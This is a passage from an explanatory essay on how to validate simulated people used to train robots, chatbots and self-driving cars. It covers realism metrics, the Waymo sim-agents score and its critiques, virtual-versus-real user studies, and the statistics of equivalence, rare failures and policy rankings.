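The missing test matters because the simulated patients may be too easy to help. Huang and colleagues built them with one of the two methods in *PSI-Bench*, where most patients began to show insight by about their third message. The training conversations contain only five patient messages, so the chatbot may have had little practice with patients who make no progress. The patients were instructed, though, to be hesitant and brief, which may have reduced the problem.

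The clinicians' ratings also measure whether the chatbot does what a good therapist does, which may not make a patient feel better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the chatbot improves symptoms. This can be tested, and they cite a randomised trial of another chatbot, Therabot, in which people's depression and anxiety improved significantly.

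## How to validate a simulated person

Validating a human model means finding out how accurately it represents people for a stated use. Sparnaaij and Duives (2025), in *Calibration, validation & verification*, distinguish this from verification, which only checks that the program does what its designers intended. To verify a pedestrian model, for example, an engineer can send a simulated person towards a wall and check that they don't walk through it. Real pedestrians rarely walk straight at walls, but the test quickly exposes a coding error. A model can pass every such test and still represent people inaccurately.

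It makes sense to begin with the cheap checks and move on to the expensive ones, since each can miss something:

| Step | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| State the use, and the agent's decisions that depend on people | Behaviour nobody thought of |
| Compare the human model with recordings | Reactions to the agent |
| Let real people meet the agent in virtual reality or a laboratory | How people behave outside an experiment |
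| Check whether the simulator ranks policies as people do | Faults that all the tested policies share |

### Starting from the decision

A delivery robot in a hotel lobby has to decide when to slow down, which side to pass on and whether to go first at a doorway. An engineer can list these decisions and the human behaviour each depends on, such as how often people yield or how early they turn. The simulated guests need to match real people in these behaviours much more than in how they swing their arms.

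The list also helps to decide what to measure. For *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024) interviewed experts from industry and universities. Avoiding collisions was the only measure that all the experts considered important. Their other priorities varied, so Tsoi and colleagues recommend establishing safety first and then choosing measures to suit the application.

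Next, the engineer needs situations to test. Sparnaaij and Duives build theirs from the shape of the space, the directions in which people walk, the level of crowding and the kind of people present. In their example, a model for evacuating an office building has to handle one-way and two-way flows in five kinds of space, plus crossing flows where corridors meet. With three versions of each space and two levels of crowding, this comes to 66 scenarios. (The chapter gives 54, because it adds up 2 × 5 + 1 as nine.)

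Few teams can test that many scenarios, so Sparnaaij and Duives rank them by how important they are for the intended use and how varied the behaviour in them is. They then remove any scenario without data but record it, because the model may perform badly there without anyone knowing.

### Standards for evacuation models

Fire safety engineers have used simulated crowds for years to check whether people could leave a building in time. In 2013 they still had no international standard for testing these simulations. According to NIST (2013), the US standards institute, testers often used inconsistent procedures or borrowed tests designed for other purposes, such as evacuating passenger ships.

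The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later published such a standard, *Fire safety engineering* (2020), and confirmed it in June 2026. The standard has separate chapters on verification and validation, and calls for tests of individual components as well as of the whole model. It also covers how to quantify uncertainty and set criteria for accepting a model.

The standard doesn't prescribe a level of accuracy. ISO holds that the accuracy a model needs depends on its purpose, and that some components can be inaccurate as long as users know the size of the error and the model's limits. This principle is useful for robotics too, but the tests are less so. Sparnaaij and Duives count four guidelines for verifying pedestrian models, all of which concern evacuation. An engineer can learn a lot about bottlenecks from a crowd heading for the exits, but very little about how one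 guest responds to a robot.

### Comparing with recordings

A basic check on a simulated crowd is whether people slow down as the crowd gets denser. Real pedestrians walk freely when there is less than about one person per square metre. The number of people who get through in a given time peaks at between about 1.5 and 2.5 people per square metre, depending on the place and the people, and above about three the crowd is congested. A model that gets walking speed right in an empty lobby may make people walk far too fast in a full one, so engineers should plot speed against density for both the real and the simulated crowd.

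For individual paths, the usual measure is the average displacement error,

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ x̂ₜ − xₜ ‖,

where x̂ₜ is the simulated person's position at step t, xₜ is the recorded one and T is the number of steps. This measure can favour a very strange model. Suppose half the guests in a lobby pass half a metre to the left of a thin pillar and half pass half a metre to the right. One model sends everybody straight through the pillar, while another picks a side at random, as the guests do. At the pillar, the model that ignores it is always wrong by 0.5 metres. The random model is exactly right half the time and wrong by a metre the other half, so its average error is also 0.5 metres. If the engineer squares the errors before averaging them, as some common measures do, the model that walks through the pillar wins by 0.25 to 0.50.

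The average sideways position doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is zero for the guests and for both models. Only comparing the full distributions of positions shows that real people never walk where the pillar is. One way to compare distributions is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60 per cent of real guests have crossed the lobby after 15 seconds but only 40 per cent of simulated ones have, the statistic is at least 0.2.

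Validating a simulated person takes more than one measure. Sparnaaij and Duives warn that a model adjusted to let the right number of people through a bottleneck may still spread the waiting crowd wrongly in front of it. Adding a measure closely related to one already in use, such as walking speed alongside travel time, provides little new information. Any model with random elements also needs many runs, because a single run may perform well by chance.

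### Scoring the realism of road users

Self-driving car developers have gone furthest in turning such comparisons into a single score. In the competition that Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe, each team receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. A scene can contain up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. For each of nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, the organisers build a histogram from the 32 simulated futures and look up how probable it makes the recorded one:

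m = exp[ (1/T) Σₜ log q(xₜ) ].

Here xₜ is the recorded value at step t, and q(xₜ) is the share of simulated values that fall in the same histogram bar as xₜ. If q is 0.4 for half the steps and 0.1 for the other half, m is 0.2. The overall score is a weighted average of the nine results, and in 2023 collisions and leaving the road had double weight.

An exact copy of the recording scored 0.722 rather than 1, because each histogram pools all eight seconds. A car that brakes to a stop has many different speeds in that time, so each speed gets only a small share of the histogram. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as the practical ceiling. The best entry scored 0.645, and a model in which everyone kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287.

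The score rewards variety, as the pillar example suggests it should. One prediction model scored 0.338 when it produced the same future 32 times and 0.421 when it produced different ones. The ranking also depended on the measure, since the winner's average displacement error was almost twice the next team's.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found several faults in the score. One test changed the recorded trajectories only by deleting every collision and every departure from the road. The edited trajectories scored only 0.72, far below an exact copy of the recordings. Many of the deleted errors probably never happened. In a sample of 5,000 scenes of ordinary driving, 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road, and Cornelisse attributed the collisions almost entirely to labelling mistakes.

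The score also falls much more when collisions are spread across many futures than when they are all in one. On a cleaned set of scenes, a perfect copy scored 0.82. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 futures, the score fell to 0.57. Adding a collision at every step of a single future hardly changed the score.

Cornelisse would therefore measure safety separately from realism. Montali and colleagues have the opposite worry, that teams will remove collisions that belong in a realistic simulation. Some real drivers are distracted, and a bad planner should crash into them in simulation. This seems the stronger point when engineers use a human model to test an agent, provided the mistakes in the data are real. Reporting collisions separately and checking a sample by hand would partly address both concerns.

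A high realism score doesn't guarantee that simulated drivers are competent either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often and completed fewer tasks than self-play policies that scored about 0.725.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the competition scores only selected road users, mostly those with long enough recorded tracks. The paper instead compares the behaviour of everyone moving in the scene. According to the competition's current page, Waymo's *Sim Agents*, anyone who enters after the simulation begins doesn't count. That would exclude a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and Montali and colleagues acknowledge that a planner needs to be careful around such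 hidden areas.

### What recordings can't show

Recordings made without the agent contain no reactions to it, so they can't show whether a human model reacts correctly. Suppose two pedestrian models differ only in that people in the first step aside when a robot is two metres away, while people in the second never do. In a scene without a robot, both models produce the same paths, so they get the same scores for speed, displacement error and spread, however many recordings the engineer collects. But a robot trained with the first model could learn very different habits from one trained with the second.

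Recordings that include the agent are better, but they only show reactions to what it did at the time. Waymo's data include its own car and people's responses to it. If that car always left pedestrians plenty of room, the data can't show how they would react to less. In the competition, each team also simulates the car with its own policy. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the simulated road users with driving policies that the teams don't control, which would be harder and more informative.

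Biswas and colleagues accept this limit for their benchmark of replayed pedestrians. They recommend it as a cheap and repeatable way to compare robots during development, but still consider real-world experiments necessary for a full evaluation.

### Letting people take the simulated person's place

To test reactions, the engineer can run the same policy in the same situations with real people, then compare how the real and simulated people behaved. This is a closed-loop test, because the person and the agent respond to each other step by step. Virtual reality suits encounters that might hurt someone, and Erickson and colleagues were using it when they discovered that their simulated patients lacked flexible waists. A laboratory is better when the experience of being near a real machine matters.

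People differ from one another, so a simulated person should not have to match them perfectly. The engineer can split the human participants into two groups, measure how closely the groups agree, and use that level of agreement as the ceiling for the model. On the User-Sim Index, for example, groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, so a simulated customer's score should be compared with 92.7, not 100. If a model matches one group better than a second group of people does, it has probably learned the peculiarities of the people it was built from.

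Participants may also behave differently because they are in an experiment. Biswas and colleagues warn that people who have to follow set paths to fixed targets can move unnaturally. Outside an experiment, a guest with a heavy suitcase and a taxi waiting has more to think about than the robot.

### A study with 160 people

Virtual encounters are simulations too, so their results may differ from those of real encounters. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using four groups of 40 participants. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory. Another used a keyboard to steer an avatar through a virtual copy of the laboratory. The third group watched videos of the real encounters, and the fourth watched videos of the virtual ones.

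Participants did two tasks with the robot, and video viewers watched the same tasks. In the first, the person followed the robot around obstacles. In the second, they looked for fake artworks. The robot led the person to a picture, asked them to count something in it, drove away while they counted and came back towards them afterwards. The table shows the ratings that differed significantly between real and virtual encounters, with participants and video viewers combined.

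| Rating | Task | Real | Virtual | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence (1–7) | Following | 4.85 | 4.55 | 0.04 |
| Robot's understanding of people (1–5) | Following | 2.23 | 2.56 | 0.01 |
| Robot's understanding of people (1–5) | Artworks | 2.47 | 2.79 | 0.03 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | Both | 2.45 | 3.15 | 0.004 |
| Effort (1–7) | Both | 2.51 | 3.18 | 0.009 |
| Frustration (1–7) | Both | 1.68 | 2.21 | 0.017 |

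People thought the virtual robot was slightly less competent but better at understanding them. Tsoi and colleagues suspect this was because the avatars behaved more simply than real people, so the robot had less to misunderstand. If so, a virtual test could overstate how well a robot understands people, which is what a social robot most needs to get right.

People who took part also rated the robot differently from people who watched, but the direction of the difference varied by task. In the artworks task, participants rated the robot's competence higher than watchers did (5.56 against 5.20). In the following task, people who met the real robot rated its competence lower than people who watched the same encounters on video (4.65 against 5.05). So an engineer can't correct video ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

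Most of the differences are small, and the groups differed in more than the encounter, because Tsoi and colleagues recruited locally for the group that met the real robot and online for the others. The study is still good evidence that opinions gathered in a virtual world may not carry over to a real one. But it relied on questionnaires and didn't measure how far people kept from the robot, so it can't show whether their movements would carry over better.

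### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Tsoi and colleagues found no significant difference in discomfort between meeting the real robot and meeting the virtual one. This result alone doesn't show that virtual encounters are good enough for measuring discomfort. A significance test measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and with few participants, even a sizeable difference may not produce surprising data.

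With 40 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two averages extends about 0.44 standard deviations either way. Even if the measured averages were identical, the true difference could still be 0.4 standard deviations. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, a study of this size would miss it about four times in ten.

In the study's artworks task, people who met the real robot rated it 2.06 for discomfort on a seven-point scale, and those who watched videos of the real encounters rated it 1.71. The difference was not significant (p = 0.06), but its rough 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.72, so the results are compatible with no difference and with one of 0.7 points.

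To show that two things are equivalent, the engineer has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter. The whole confidence interval for the difference (conventionally the 90 per cent one) then has to fall inside that margin. This usually takes many more people than finding no significant difference. With a margin of 0.3 standard deviations and no true difference, a study would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence. A finding that a human model "does not differ significantly" from real people therefore doesn't show that they are equivalent, because a small study can produce that result for almost any model.

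### No failures in 300 encounters

A robot that has met 300 people without hitting anyone may still hit people fairly often. If it fails in a proportion p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So 300 encounters without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. At a 1 per cent failure rate, a robot that passes 1,000 people a day would fail about ten times a day.

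As a rule of thumb, n encounters without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, a team would need about 30,000 failure-free encounters, which is why simulation is attractive for testing safety. But a simulated encounter counts towards that total only if the simulated person fails to get out of the way about as often as a real person would.

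The encounters also have to be independent. If ten volunteers each meet the robot 30 times, they soon learn what it does, and the results are much less useful for predicting how a new person would behave than results from 300 people who each meet it once.

### Whether the simulator ranks policies as people do

An engineer often uses a simulator to choose between policies. For this purpose the scores can all be wrong, as long as the better policies come out on top. To measure how well the simulator's ranking agrees with people's, the engineer can calculate Spearman's rank correlation,

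ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ n (n² − 1) ],

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks and n is the number of policies. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Policy | Rank in simulation | Rank with people | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Despite this seemingly high correlation, an engineer relying on the simulator would have released policy A when people preferred B. If people had instead ranked the policies 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, the correlation would also have been 0.8, but the simulator's top-ranked policy would have been the right one. The engineer should therefore also report how much worse the simulator's top-ranked policy is than the one people prefer.

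Five policies are also very few. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 score 0.8 or more, so a random ranking would do so about one time in 15. The result also depends heavily on which policies are tested. A blind robot is easy to distinguish from a careful one in simulation, but the engineer probably needs help choosing between two careful ones. In Assistive VR Gym, for instance, the original and revised policies scored about the same in simulation, while people clearly preferred the revised ones.

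This test also has a ceiling. If two groups' rankings of the same five policies have a correlation of 0.8, a simulator that reaches 0.8 with either group is doing about as well as another group of people would.

### A protocol for ratings in the real world

To rank policies by people's judgement, researchers need ratings that other teams can repeat. In *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, Pirk, Lee and colleagues propose five short encounters between one person and one robot. They meet head-on, at a doorway, at a blind corner and twice at an intersection. In one intersection encounter the robot should wait, and in the other the person waves it through.

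Immediately after each encounter, the person rates how much they agree with four or five statements, such as that the robot obstructed them or that it was clear what it was trying to do. The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the scores reversed for negative statements. A run takes 15 to 45 seconds and the ratings another 20 to 40, so a team can collect many ratings in a day.

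In the head-on encounter, three people rated the same policy 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8 on average. One person who rated it in three separate sets of runs gave it averages of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. Pirk and colleagues then compared a standard controller, which averaged 2.2, with one that also learned from 300 demonstrations of considerate driving, which averaged 4.3. Differences between raters are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The protocol can evidently tell a poor policy from a good one, but it is less clear whether it could tell two good ones apart.

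Ratings also varied between people and places, which the averages don't show. The three people's average ratings for whether it was clear what the robot wanted to do were 3.4, 2.2 and 2.5. When the team ran the waving encounter in two parts of the building, average agreement that the robot had slowed down and stopped was 3.8 in one and 1.8 in the other. Three people are also too few to show how much the public would agree. The instructions tell participants that the robot is supposed to yield, which a guest in a lobby wouldn't know.

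The best argument for asking people on the spot comes from a run at the blind corner, where the robot drove onto a participant's foot. An observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant gave it very poor ratings. A simulator that represents people as discs would also fail to detect the contact if the discs didn't include their feet.

### People missing from the tests

A human model can match people well on average but be badly wrong about some of them. Commuters walk faster than tourists and accept smaller gaps. Sparnaaij and Duives note that students in an experiment are much more alike than the people in a station. An engineer who removes scenarios without recordings also drops anyone who is absent from the data.

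Closed-loop tests often exclude the same people. Participants who met the real robot in Tsoi and colleagues' study had to be able to walk comfortably and stand for 20 to 30 minutes. This was reasonable for the tasks, but it excluded many of the people who would have the most trouble with a robot's poor social behaviour. A validation method can even penalise a model for simulating such people. RIGID, for example, would probably score a strong tremor as unnatural.

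A large total can still include too few people from small groups. If 5 per cent of the people in those 300 clean encounters used a wheelchair, the robot met only 15 wheelchair users. For them, the same calculation rules out only failure rates above about 18 per cent. The engineer therefore has to recruit more people from small groups than their share of the population would suggest, and report results for each group separately. If the budget doesn't allow this, the documentation should at least name the groups nobody has tested.

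### After the policy changes

Sparnaaij and Duives advise revalidating a pedestrian model when using it in a new context. They give the example of taking a model validated for evacuations, where most people walk the same way, and using it for a busy station, where people cross paths and meet head-on. A new robot policy can change the context just as much, even if the robot stays in the same place. If the robot waited at every doorway under the old policy, tests from then can't show how people respond when it goes first.

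Waymo requires the simulated road users in its competition to be separate from the car's policy, so that developers could reuse them with new releases of the car's software. However, the road users may not respond correctly to a new release that behaves differently, for example by merging more assertively.

After training a new policy, the engineer needs to test with real people only the situations that were rare or absent in the last round of tests, such as much smaller gaps or more frequent stops. They can find these by running the policy with the existing human model. If people respond differently from the model, the engineer corrects the model, retrains the policy and checks again. People change too, as the table-tennis players did after rallying with the robot, so a robot that has been in the same building for a year may need new tests even if its software is the same.

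### When a crude model is enough

All this takes a lot of resources, and sometimes a simple human model will do. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator in which cars follow hand-written rules, scored 0.653 for realism in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). That is low for the 2024 version of the Waymo score, where Cornelisse puts 0.72 in the middle or lower part of the table. But SUMO needs far fewer parameters and much less computing than learned models, and an engineer can read its rules to see why a simulated car did something.

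A crude model is good enough if its errors don't change the decision. The engineer can check this by varying the uncertain settings across their plausible range and seeing whether the same policy still performs best. In the doorway example, the robot should push through only if more than 95.5 per cent of people yield, so the engineer only needs to know whether the real rate is above or below that threshold. If 90 out of 100 people yielded to a robot at a real doorway, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 82 to 95 per cent. That is all below the threshold, so the robot should wait.

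The same data might not be enough for a different decision. If the penalty for a collision were 4 points instead of 10, because the robot was light and padded, the threshold would fall to 90 per cent, in the middle of that interval. The engineer would then need more encounters, or a model that could identify which people were likely to yield.
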